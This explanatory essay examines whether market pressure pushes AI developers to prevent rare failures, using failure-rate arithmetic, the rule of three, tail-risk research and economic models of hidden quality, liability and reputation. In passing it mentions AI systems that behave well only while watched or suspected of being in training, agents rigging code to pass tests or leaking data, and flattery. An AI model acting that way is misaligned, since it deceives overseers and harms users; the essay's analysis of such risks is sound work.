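# Rare AI failures at scale and the limits of market pressure for reliability

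## How rare failures add up across billions of uses

A rare failure of an AI system is a harmful output or action so infrequent that most users never encounter it. For instance, a chatbot might state a dangerous drug dose once in a million answers. Whether its developer has a commercial reason to prevent such failures depends on who notices them and who bears the consequences, and both depend on the failure rate and the number of uses.

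A hypothetical chatbot fails once in a million interactions, where an interaction is one request and its answer. It has 300 million users, who each have ten interactions a day, or 3,650 a year. The chance that a user gets through a year without a failure is 0.999999^3,650, or about 99.64%, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 0.36%. The average wait for a failure is about 274 years. After sixty years of daily use, about four in five users would still not have seen one.

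The developer's deployment scale, meaning the total number of interactions the system handles in real use, is 3 billion a day, so a one-in-a-million failure happens about 3,000 times a day. A business customer falls between an individual user and the developer. For example, a bank that runs its help line on the same chatbot might handle ten million interactions a month.

| Who is watching | Interactions | Failures to expect | Average gap between failures |
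|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 3,650 a year | 0.00365 a year | 274 years |
| A business customer | 10 million a month | 10 a month | 3 days |
| The developer | 3 billion a day | 3,000 a day | 29 seconds |

A single user's experience is also very poor evidence of the failure rate. If the chatbot were ten times worse and failed once in 100,000 interactions, about 96% of users would still get through a year without a failure, compared with 99.6% at the lower rate. Hardly anyone could tell the two products apart by using them, even though the worse one would produce 27,000 more failures every day.

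The scale in the example is realistic, and already low for the largest systems. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from late September, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT alone has passed that number, with more than 100 million paying users, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed on 3 December 2026 in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The best public count of messages is from mid-2025, when about 700 million weekly users sent roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a digest of an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. At the same rate per user, 1.2 billion users would send a little over 4 billion messages a day. The true number may well be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the product more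 often over time.

Growth in use raises the number of failures even when the system stays the same. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT went from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. If the failure rate and the number of messages per user stayed the same, daily failures would rise by a fifth. The rate of one in a million is an assumption chosen for round numbers, not a measurement of any product.

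### What "rare" can mean

One in a million is the average failure rate per interaction across all users and everything they ask, and the rate for a particular person can differ from it. Suppose that all 3,000 daily failures fall on 3 million of the 300 million users, because the chatbot mishandles something about their situation, such as a medicine they take or the language they write in. The overall rate is still one in a million, but these users encounter a failure once in 10,000 interactions. Each of them has about a 31% chance of at least one failure in a year, and the average wait for one is under three years. The other 297 million users never encounter a failure, so their satisfaction doesn't show how reliable the chatbot is for the other 3 million.

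A failure can also be rare because only unusual inputs set it off. Even the same query can produce a harmless answer on one occasion and a harmful one on the next, because a language model draws its answers partly at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer sampled for it shows the behaviour in question. Many of the queries in the study had elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%. Even a request that the model usually refuses sometimes yields useful instructions for something dangerous if a person repeats it often enough.

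Now imagine two chatbots that both fail once in a million interactions. In the first, every query has the same elicitation probability of one in a million, and failures strike like lightning. In the second, one query in a million fails every time and all the others never fail. Jones and colleagues use three measures of risk, and two of them separate these systems:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries the system receives. It is one in a million for the first chatbot and, over a day's traffic, practically certain to be 100% for the second.
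- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at one half, it is zero for the first chatbot and one in a million for the second.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one failure occurs when the system answers each of *n* queries once: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*), where each *p* is a query's elicitation probability. Over a million randomly drawn queries it comes to about 63% for both.

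(Aggregate risk is a probability, and so differs from aggregate harm, which is the harm from all of a system's failures added together, whoever suffers it.)

If a user of the first chatbot reports a failure, probably nobody will be able to reproduce it. The second chatbot fails every time it receives the same words, which helps both engineers who want to fix the failure and people who want to exploit it. Its failure rate stays at one in a million only while the triggering inputs are unusual. If one of them circulates online and a million people try it on the same day, the chatbot will fail a million more times, even though the software has not changed.

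### Frequency and severity

The total harm to expect from failures depends on their frequency and severity. It equals the number of interactions times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. If there are 3,000 failures a day and each does an average of $10 in harm, the total is $30,000 a day, a trivial sum for a company with hundreds of millions of users. If the average is $10,000, the total is $30 million a day, or about $11 billion a year.

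The average can mislead when a few failures are far worse than the others. Suppose that of 3,000 failures in a day, 2,999 each waste a dollar's worth of someone's time and one costs a million dollars. That one failure accounts for 99.7% of the day's harm, so a developer that fixed all the others would barely reduce the total.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and an input catastrophic if it would lead to such behaviour. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that is generally safe and useful but, for some project description, would suggest an action causing large-scale harm. A system with 3 billion interactions a day handles about 11 trillion in ten years. For its developer to expect fewer than one catastrophe in that time, the rate per interaction would have to be below one in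 11 trillion, which is about ten million times lower than one in a million.

### Average case and worst case

Average-case reliability is how well a system does on typical uses, which is what most customers experience. Worst-case behaviour is what it does on the inputs or occasions where it does the most harm. The chatbot in the example has an average-case reliability of 99.9999%, but that number doesn't measure how bad the failures are in the remaining 0.0001% of uses.

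A developer that wants to please its users has good reason to improve the average interaction. Suppose the chatbot also gives a mildly irritating answer once in every hundred interactions, so each user gets one about every ten days. If engineers halved that rate, each user would get one every twenty days, a change many people would notice, and the product would give 15 million fewer irritating answers a day. If they instead removed every one-in-a-million failure, the typical user would be unlikely to notice, because they would otherwise encounter one only every 274 years on average.

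The Alignment Research Center points out that developers typically train machine learning systems to maximise average-case performance, which can fail to control the probability of rare events that cause significant harm. Training adjusts a model to raise its average score over many examples, so a kind of input that makes up a millionth of the examples carries about a millionth of the weight, unless the developer penalises failures on it much more heavily.

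Developers try to correct for this with adversarial training, in which a red team (people or programs that attack the system) looks for inputs that produce harmful behaviour, and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer do so. The Alignment Research Center lists several ways a model can still misbehave after this training. Ordinary users may enter inputs that the red team never considered, and hostile users may search harder than the red team did. A sufficiently capable system might also deliberately avoid misbehaving while it suspects that it is in training. So even after a determined search for bad cases, good average performance does not establish how bad the worst case could be.

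### How much clean use proves a system safe

Under the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance equals 5% when *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is then about 3/*n*. Any higher rate would produce a record with no failures less than 5% of the time.

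*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) illustrates the rule with proofreading. A reader who finds no typo in 20 pages can put the chance of a typo on each page below 15%, and after 200 clean pages, below 1.5%. This upper limit falls in proportion to the number of pages checked but never reaches zero. Surgeons have the same problem with more at stake. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged doctors to remember the rule whenever the literature reports a complication rate of zero, or when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure.

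Under the rule, 95% confidence that the chatbot's failure rate is below one in a million requires about three million failure-free trials. At ten interactions a day, one user would take about 820 years to accumulate them. The bank would take nine days, if someone checked every answer and could recognise a bad one. Tests before release are usually far smaller. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand clean answers support only the conclusion that the rate is below 0.3%. At 3 billion interactions a day, a rate just under that would mean almost 9 million daily failures.

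Even a test of three million trials is hard to pass. A system with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million would complete it without a failure only 5% of the time. To pass about three times in four, a system would need a failure rate of one in ten million, which is ten times better than the standard being tested.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, describe 3/*n* as an approximate upper limit on the underlying rate and criticise people who treat it as a limit of three on the number of future events. The bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. If a failure needs an odd phrasing that no tester typed, we can learn almost nothing from three million trials without a failure about what happens once people start typing it.

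### The argument under test

One argument for leaving the behaviour of AI to the market is that people pay for AI because it does what they want. They switch to a competitor if a product deceives them, injures them or destroys their work, and business buyers switch sooner than most because they have money and reputations at stake. By this reasoning, a system that has kept hundreds of millions of users has passed a long and severe test, so commercially successful AI must already be well behaved.

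The case for market pressure is persuasive for faults that customers meet often, but rare failures could escape that pressure in several ways. A user with a 0.36% yearly chance of meeting one has no experience of such failures to help them choose between products. Someone who does suffer one may never connect the harm with the chatbot's answer, or may not be a customer. A developer that knows about all 3,000 daily failures may still find that fixing them costs more than the sales lost because of them. The developer's incentives depend on the priced share, the fraction of expected total harm that comes back to it as a cost through lost sales, damages, insurance premiums or reputation.

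There are three main views about how much of the harm from rare failures developers pay for, and what could raise that share. The first is that customers choose products for their average reliability, and developers never pay for most of the harm from rare failures. The opposing view is that commercial pressure does give developers a reason to address these failures, because developers and large business customers can see problems that individual users cannot, and contracts, insurers and bad publicity turn those problems into financial costs. The third view is that the market may leave a gap, but courts can close it through liability law by making developers pay for the harm their systems cause.

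## The view that customer demand leaves rare failures unpriced

Customers may pay for safety even when failures are rare. Suppose that each failure of the hypothetical chatbot does $1,000 of harm, all of it to the user who receives the bad answer. At one failure in a million interactions, a user who makes 3,650 requests a year can expect $3.65 of harm a year. An otherwise identical chatbot that fails a hundredth as often would cut this to about 4 cents. A user who knew both figures and cared only about the average loss would pay up to $3.61 a year more for the second chatbot. Across 300 million users, these payments would total about $1.08 billion, equal to the harm avoided, so the developer could afford any improvement that cost less than the harm it prevented.

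Users would pay the same total if failures fell unevenly. If only 3 million people were at risk and knew it, each could expect $365 of harm a year and would pay about $361 for the better chatbot, which again totals $1.08 billion. Users who dislike risk would pay more than their average loss, as people do when they buy insurance.

Economists apply the same reasoning to product injuries. Daughety and Reinganum's survey, *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), reports an argument by Polinsky and Shavell that the law needs to make firms pay only for harm to third parties. In their argument, firms already bear the harm that consumers expect to suffer themselves, because a dangerous product sells for less.

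The argument that demand leaves rare failures unpriced therefore depends on how real users differ from this fully informed one. Real users cannot see which chatbot is safer, and they tend to neglect rare events they have not experienced. Much of the harm falls on other people, and victims may never find out what caused it.

### Hidden quality

The usual argument for competition is that buyers will choose the seller with the better product. Rasmusen (2019), in *Asymmetric Information*, points out that this assumes buyers know which product is better. When failures are very rare, users can hardly learn which product is better from their own experience.

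George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, analysed what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of the best cars find this price too low and withdraw their cars. This lowers the average quality of the remaining cars and therefore the price buyers will offer, and in the worst case the market collapses.

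A milder version could affect chatbots. Suppose the better of two chatbots costs $1 more per user per year to provide but prevents $3.61 of harm, so the improvement is well worth making. If users cannot tell the two apart, both sell at the same price, and the developer of the better one earns $1 less per user. If that developer drops the improvement to save money, society loses about $784 million a year, after subtracting the cost of the improvement.

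Sellers in Akerlof's model know the quality of what they sell, but an AI developer may not know how often its chatbot fails. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 million failure-free trials to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 100 million. A developer whose chatbot is more reliable than its competitors' may therefore have trouble proving it.

A warranty could partly replace proof of reliability. A promise to pay users $1,000 for every failure would cost the developer of the worse chatbot $3.65 per user per year and the developer of the better one less than 4 cents, so offering it would be a sign of quality. This would work only if users recognised failures and claimed the money, because if few did, the developer of the worse chatbot could make the same promise at almost no cost.

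### How people learn about rare events

Psychologists call a choice a decision from description when people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and a decision from experience when they learn by trying. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the difference with a childhood vaccine. Parents who look it up read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures afterwards. Doctors have the same statistic, but they may worry less than the parents do because they have vaccinated many children and rarely seen a serious side effect.

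Hertwig and colleagues asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles for real money. Half the students read descriptions of the gambles. The others saw two buttons, and each click showed one random outcome of that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play.

One of the six problems resembles a decision about whether to pay for safety. The students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction we would expect if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

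One reason was that the students explored only briefly, typically clicking about 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem above, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Recent outcomes also predicted their choices better than earlier ones, and a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently.

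Later research found a smaller average effect. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, collected 80 data sets containing more than 45,000 decisions from experience. Where they could compare these with decisions from description, the average gap was 9.7 percentage points. The gap was about 20 points for choices between a risky option and a certain one, and in these choices it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap nearly disappeared on one measure and shrank substantially on another.

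This last finding weakens the case for applying the experiments to AI, because a choice between two chatbots is a choice between two risky options. But the measure on which the gap nearly disappeared is based only on the rarer of two unlikely outcomes. Wulff and colleagues suggest that the other measure may suit choices between risky options better.

Researchers have also disagreed about the cause. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, recount Fox and Hadar's objection that the gap comes from sampling error. People who have tried something only a few times have usually seen too few rare events, so on this account they may be responding sensibly to what they saw. Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause, but that a gap remained even when people's samples closely matched the true probabilities.

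The dispute matters little for rare AI failures, since either explanation leaves customers too willing to accept the risk. The bigger uncertainty is whether the results extend to events this rare. Hertwig and colleagues counted any probability of 20% or less as rare, and the lowest they tested was 2.5%, 25,000 times as high as one in a million. At one in a million, nearly all users will have seen no failures, so small samples alone would be enough to make them ignore the risk.

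The same research suggests that people who read about a rare risk tend to give it too much weight rather than too little, so a widely reported AI failure could cost a developer more in sales than its frequency warrants.

### Harm to other people and harm with no visible cause

Even a perfectly informed user has no selfish reason to pay to prevent harm to someone else. If $900 of each $1,000 loss falls on other people, the most a self-interested user would pay for the better chatbot drops from $3.61 to 36 cents a year. All users together would pay at most $108 million a year for an improvement that still prevents $1.08 billion of harm.

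Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, gives the example of AI tools that write code. If a software engineer uses such a tool and the code contains a security flaw, the people who later use the software suffer most. They never used the tool and have little recourse against the company that made it. Kolt compares this to carbon emissions, which harm people other than the producer.

Several things make the problem worse. The victims may struggle to hold the tool's developer responsible, partly because the engineer who failed to check the code may also be at fault. If each victim loses only a little, they have trouble organising a joint response, even when their total losses are large. If the engineers cannot judge how secure the code is, they will not pay more for a safer tool. They may not even ask for one if they believe no developer can supply it.

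The line between customers and third parties is not always clear. Goldberg and Zipursky, disputing Polinsky and Shavell, give the example of a smoker whose family breathes the smoke at home. Business uses of AI can be similarly ambiguous. When a bank runs its help line on a chatbot, the bank chooses and pays for the system, but its account holders receive any wrong answers.

Harm can also go unpriced when it falls on a paying customer who never learns the cause. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice may blame the illness, the medicine or their own memory. They will probably keep using the chatbot, and other customers will learn nothing. Rare failures are especially easy to miss because the victim has probably never heard of a similar case.

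Kolt is mainly concerned with "algorithmic black swans", which are extreme and unpredictable disasters caused by AI, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He argues that market forces are unlikely to prevent them because AI developers bear "only a fraction" of the costs of the harm they may cause. Competition also discourages caution, since a company that holds back its most impressive system may lose money and reputation, and safeguards can make a product less capable or less profitable. Kolt acknowledges that leading developers employ safety teams and that several have published joint recommendations for releasing language models, but he thinks these recommendations mainly address the immediate risks of current systems.

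His argument only partly applies to thousands of small, separate failures. A disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay, but a large developer could afford to pay $1,000 for each of 3,000 daily failures, or $3 million a day. Harm to outsiders and uncertainty about causes are still problems in both cases. Organising many people with small losses is probably harder when failures are scattered than after a disaster that everyone notices.

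### The priced-share model

A simple model shows how these obstacles affect a developer's spending. Let *x* be the amount the developer spends each year on care, meaning testing, safeguards and anything else that reduces failures, and let *H*(*x*) be the expected aggregate harm that remains. The total cost to society is *x* + *H*(*x*), which is lowest when the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of harm.

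A developer with a priced share of *s* instead bears a cost of *x* + *sH*(*x*). It keeps spending until the last dollar prevents $1/*s* of harm. If the share is one tenth, for example, the developer will spend another dollar only if that dollar prevents at least $10 of harm.

The original chatbot causes $1.095 billion of harm a year. Suppose each extra $1 million of care removes about 2% of the remaining harm, so spending *x* on care leaves harm of *H*(*x*) = 1,095 × e^(−*x*/50), with all amounts in millions of dollars. An extra dollar of care prevents *H*/50 dollars of harm. The developer stops adding care when *s* × *H*/50 = 1, which leaves 50/*s* million dollars of harm.

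| Priced share | Spending on care per year | Remaining harm per year | Failures per day | Care plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0 | $1,095 million | 3,000 | $1,095 million |
| 10% | $39 million | $500 million | 1,370 | $539 million |
| 50% | $120 million | $100 million | 274 | $220 million |
| 100% | $154 million | $50 million | 137 | $204 million |
| 200% | $189 million | $25 million | 68 | $214 million |

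The developer takes too little care when its share is below 100% and too much when it is above. At 200%, it spends an extra $35 million to prevent another $25 million of harm. Even the best outcome leaves 137 failures a day, because preventing more of them would cost more than the harm they do.

The total cost to society rises steeply as the share falls. It is about $15 million above the minimum at a share of 50%, and $335 million above it at 10%. Below about 4.6%, the developer spends nothing on preventing these failures. The exact figures depend on the assumed effect of spending, which would differ between real systems and kinds of failure.

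Several moderate obstacles can combine to leave the developer bearing a very small share of the harm. Suppose that half of the harm falls on users, that users trace a fifth of this harm to the chatbot, and that the developer's lost sales amount to half of the harm they trace. Lost sales then equal only 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%, of the total harm. If the developer faced no other costs, it would spend about $4.5 million on care and leave $1 billion of harm. Legal damages, insurance premiums and wider damage to its reputation would raise its share, but users may reward some harmful behaviour, such as flattery, which would lower it.

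In the model, the developer bears the same fraction of the harm from every failure. In practice, its incentive to prevent failures depends on how much each additional failure would hurt it. If its reputation would suffer equally from 1,000 failures a day and from 3,000, concern for its reputation gives it no reason to reduce failures from 3,000 to 1,000.

Michael Spence's *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977) analysed one reason prices may reflect only a small share of the cost of failures. In his model, consumers misjudge how reliable a product is, and the market generally fails as a result. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* lists the paper among the early formal models in the field. Polinsky and Rogerson's *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* assumes that consumers underestimate their losses and examines which liability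 rule would best correct the outcome.

The priced share depends on how much people's beliefs change when a product improves. Users who greatly overestimate the danger, and think every chatbot fails once in 10,000 interactions, will still pay nothing extra for a safer one because they believe it is just as dangerous as the rest. Akerlof's buyers may judge average quality correctly and still be unable to recognise a good product. In both cases, a developer that makes its system safer receives little of the benefit.

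### Jagged reliability and excessive caution

Quality can also be hidden within a single product. An AI system may answer one request correctly and a very similar one wrongly, and users often cannot tell in advance which it will do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) examines how this unevenness affects people's decisions to use AI.

In the model, tasks lie along a line. The AI has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them, so its expected error is greatest in the middle of a wide gap. Gans compares the line to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. In the same way, users' tasks fall disproportionately into the wide gaps, where the AI is least reliable.

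A benchmark, or standard test, that gives every gap equal weight will therefore make the AI look better than it is in use. When the known points are scattered at random, users experience twice the average error that the benchmark shows. Doubling the density of known points halves both errors, so users still experience twice the benchmark's figure.

This difference can lead organisations to use too much AI. Suppose managers adopt a system if its benchmark error is low enough for the benefits to outweigh the mistakes. Workers experience twice that error, so a system that barely passes this test will leave them worse off on average if they rely on it for everything. Gans finds that this remains true until the benchmark error falls to half the level managers accept.

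The model also implies that fear of rare disasters can make adoption too cautious. People who cannot tell where an AI system fails catastrophically may avoid it even though it would be valuable for many tasks. In what Gans calls the abstention trap, cautious users give the AI only tasks they already consider safe, so they learn nothing about its performance on others. If the developer makes it reliable on some of those other tasks, users do not notice, and the improvement has no economic value until someone tries them. Sales can therefore be lower than they should be, and the developer still has little incentive to remove the failures that people fear.

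Another result is more favourable to the market. If large errors do disproportionate damage, users with a lot at stake prefer a steady system to one that is better on average but occasionally much worse, while users with little at stake prefer the better average. A developer could therefore profit by selling a steadier product to professionals.

This result depends on users knowing how each system's errors are distributed, even if they cannot predict the error on a particular task. This is hard to learn for failures that occur once in a million interactions. The errors that mislead managers in the model are also frequent enough that workers encounter them and lose trust. The result is therefore a better guide to everyday unreliability than to failures that most users never see.

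### What sales reveal about alignment

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals people intend it to pursue. If customers respond mainly to typical behaviour, a system's commercial success is good evidence that it behaves well in common situations but weak evidence about how it behaves in rare ones.

Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is equally likely to never fail or to fail once in a million interactions. If they then use it 3,650 times in a year without a failure, the probability that it never fails rises only from 50% to 50.1%, because 99.64% of users would have had the same experience with the flawed version. The same record would be overwhelming evidence against a common fault. If one answer in a hundred were bad, the chance of 3,650 good answers in a row would be less than one in a quadrillion.

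Kolt's example of code-writing tools shows how a useful product can be misaligned. Researchers found that these tools were more likely to produce flawed code when the code a programmer gave them was already flawed. Kolt regards this as an alignment problem because the tools learned to imitate fallible programmers rather than to write good code. An engineer who sees that the program runs may keep paying for the tool without ever discovering the flaw.

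Sales provide even less information about situations no customer has yet created. The Alignment Research Center's hypothetical engineering assistant could sell well for years before anyone entered the project description that makes it dangerous.

Users' combined experience is much more informative than any one user's. Together, the hypothetical chatbot's 300 million users encounter about 1.1 million failures a year, more than enough to distinguish it from a system that never fails. But this evidence can affect demand only if the victims recognise the failures and other customers hear about them.

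## The view that commercial pressure reaches rare failures

A developer may have good commercial reasons to prevent rare failures even if most users never notice them. Some customers are large enough to see failures that individuals miss, and in some uses even a tiny error rate causes frequent problems. A developer with years of future sales at stake may also fear a single bad news story.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, made a modest version of this case in *If your AI model is going to sell* (2023), shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. He argued that many of GPT-4's most remarkable improvements over earlier models were in safety, and that OpenAI's work on safety, including six months before release, gave the company a competitive advantage.

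Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports the same from the seller's side. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic* (January 2026), she said that Anthropic's safeguards had increased demand, especially from large companies, and that competitors then found they had to offer similar ones. She told a Stanford audience, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", because businesses dislike unpredictable products. But she said this had been entirely true only "until pretty recently", because customers now wanted a powerful new model that Anthropic was holding back over the risk of cyberattacks.

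Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company makes commercial pressure "even harder for ourselves" through its safety work (Fortune, 2026). Both Amodeis have a product to sell, and neither gives figures on rare failures. Daniela Amodei's examples of what businesses don't want are invented facts and harmful answers, which a business could encounter often.

A bolder thesis, "alignment by default market", holds that companies competing to sell useful and reliable products will solve alignment along the way, without government intervention. Its author roughly estimates a 15% chance that ordinary training techniques will be enough by themselves, a 30% chance that market incentives will make up the difference, a 20% chance that familiar kinds of regulation will be needed, and a 35% chance that something more unusual will be necessary. The last two add up to a 55% chance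 that the market will not be enough.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that customers and regulation will shape the values of AI systems more than developers' personal values will, because companies that ignore what customers want generally lose out to companies that don't. He concedes that a few firms may come to dominate AI development, which would weaken this pressure. He also assumes that developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, and asks only which values they will choose to build in. His argument therefore doesn't show that competition would remove rare departures from those values.

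Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made an argument that relied less on customers. In 2023 he argued that even a company that only wanted to win the race to build human-level AI should invest far more in alignment, because the ability to align such a system could be "the binding constraint" on deploying it. He expected newspapers, employees, company boards and governments to resist a system whose safety was in doubt, and he thought their response would be clumsy but intense, like the response to Covid. He also thought that developers were not on track to solve the problem, so in his view they had yet to act on this incentive.

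Critics answered that commercial incentives reward systems that appear to do what users want. A developer would have good reason to fix a chatbot that insults people, but less reason to check whether a system behaves well only while someone is watching. Aschenbrenner's argument can still hold if governments or outside testers find faults that customers cannot, but it then depends on public pressure as much as on sales.

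### Large buyers

Large buyers can compare products in a way individuals can't. Suppose the bank from the earlier example, with ten million help-line interactions a month, tries two chatbots for a month each. One fails once in a million interactions and the other once in 100,000. The bank can expect about 10 failures from the better chatbot and 100 from the worse one, a gap that would almost never occur by chance.

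This advantage shrinks quickly as customers get smaller. A law firm whose staff make 500,000 requests a year can expect one failure every two years from the better chatbot, and has a 61% chance of seeing none in a given year. Small firms may still benefit if the bank's choice becomes known or if the developer improves the product for everyone.

The bank also has to recognise the failures. If its staff check 1% of conversations and nobody complains about the rest, they will find a failure from the better chatbot about once every ten months. But the bank can also test a chatbot with thousands of difficult questions before signing a contract. Once the chatbot is in use, a wrong answer about a fee may lead to a complaint or a refund, and the bank can search its records for both. Pooling therefore works best for failures that leave a trace in the buyer's own records.

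Professional buyers can still miss common faults. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, describe an example in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The tool had learned to use antibiotic prescriptions as a signal, so in testing it was partly predicting something a doctor had already noticed. Hospitals keep detailed records of what happens to their patients, which made it possible to find the fault, but they still adopted the tool.

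### Long tasks

An AI agent carries out a task in a series of steps, such as reading files, writing code and running it. If one bad step can ruin the whole task, a small error rate per step becomes a large failure rate per task.

If each step of a task has an independent probability *p* of an error that the agent cannot recover from, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a 1,000-step task fails about 9.5% of the time.

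| Steps in the task | Tasks that fail at 1 error in 10,000 steps | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 9.5% |

Someone who gives an agent five 1,000-step tasks a week would see one fail about every two weeks at the highest of these error rates. Failures this frequent are enough to make them complain or switch to a competitor. A developer that wants to sell agents for longer tasks has to keep lowering the error rate, since a task ten times as long needs about a tenth of the error rate to succeed as often.

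A contributor to an online discussion started by ceselder argues on similar grounds that alignment research is already commercially useful, because companies don't want their agents to leak personal information or to cheat on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The contributor thinks alignment is probably the biggest obstacle to selling agents that use software tools.

But customers may stop demanding improvements while many failures remain. Suppose they are content if 99% of tasks succeed, and a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day. Then 100,000 tasks will fail each day, whether each task takes 100 steps or 100,000 steps. Longer tasks force the developer to reduce errors per step, but the number of failed tasks depends on how many failures customers will tolerate. If some of those failures seriously harm other people, better performance per step will not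 necessarily reduce that harm.

The calculation also covers only errors that spoil the task. A program with a security flaw may run as the customer expected, and so may one rigged to pass its tests, at least for a while. Market pressure against rigged code is somewhat stronger in long projects, because the code is likely to cause trouble when later work relies on it. A leak of other people's data, however, may cause the customer no trouble.

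Real errors are unlikely to be independent, either. If most of them occur in a few unusual kinds of task, fewer tasks will fail than the table suggests, and most customers will have less reason to complain.

### A name worth protecting

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), by the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, explains why a firm might keep a promise of good quality even when buyers cannot check quality in advance and no court will enforce the promise. A firm that cuts quality saves money immediately but loses future sales once customers find out. It will keep its promise if the profit from those sales outweighs the savings. The price therefore has to be higher than the cost of providing good quality, because otherwise the firm would lose no profit when customers left.

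Suppose a developer would save *k* per user by neglecting safety for a year, and earns a yearly profit of *m* per user while it keeps its reputation. If all its customers find out and leave, it loses future profits worth *m*/*r* per user today, where *r* is the interest rate. The developer therefore has no financial incentive to neglect safety as long as *m*/*r* is at least *k*, or *m* is at least *rk*. If it would save $1 per user and the interest rate is 10%, a yearly profit of 10 cents per user is enough.

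Klein and Leffler's basic model assumes that word of poor quality reaches every customer, which may not happen when failures are rare. If the probability of discovery within a year is *d*, the expected loss is *d* × *m*/*r*, and the profit needed rises to *rk*/*d*. The developer in the example needs to earn $1 per user per year if the chance of discovery is 10%, and $10 if it is 1%.

A successful developer may earn that much or more. At $20 per user per year, neglecting safety would lose money on average whenever the chance of discovery was above 0.5%, and a company with hundreds of millions of users attracts journalists, researchers and competitors looking for faults. So under the model, the largest developers have the strongest reason to be careful.

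However, this assumes that every customer leaves after a discovery. If only one in twenty does, the chance of discovery has to exceed 10% before neglect becomes unprofitable. Studies of share prices and customers after accidents have tried to measure these losses. In the concentrated industry that Barnett mentions, a dominant developer has larger profits to protect, but its customers have fewer alternatives, especially if they believe that every chatbot has the same problem.

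### Visible accidents and slow adoption

Some products cannot sell widely until their worst cases improve. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, which is only a rough guess, human drivers make one fatal decision in about ten billion. A driving system that got 99.99% of its decisions right would score very well on most standard tests for AI, but it would make a mistake every 100 miles on average.

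Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it can do dependably the "capability-reliability gap". They contrast driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and surpassed all humans within hours. Driverless cars also learned from experience, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more on the road until the existing ones had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same gap as a major barrier to useful agents, since even a mistake in booking travel or serving a customer is too expensive for an agent to learn freely by trial and error.

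This is good evidence that unreliability can hold back sales, but some of the pressure comes from regulators rather than customers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that regulation often enforces the limits, as when the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. A chatbot developer can avoid much of this pressure by selling a general product that people then use for medical or legal questions at their own risk.

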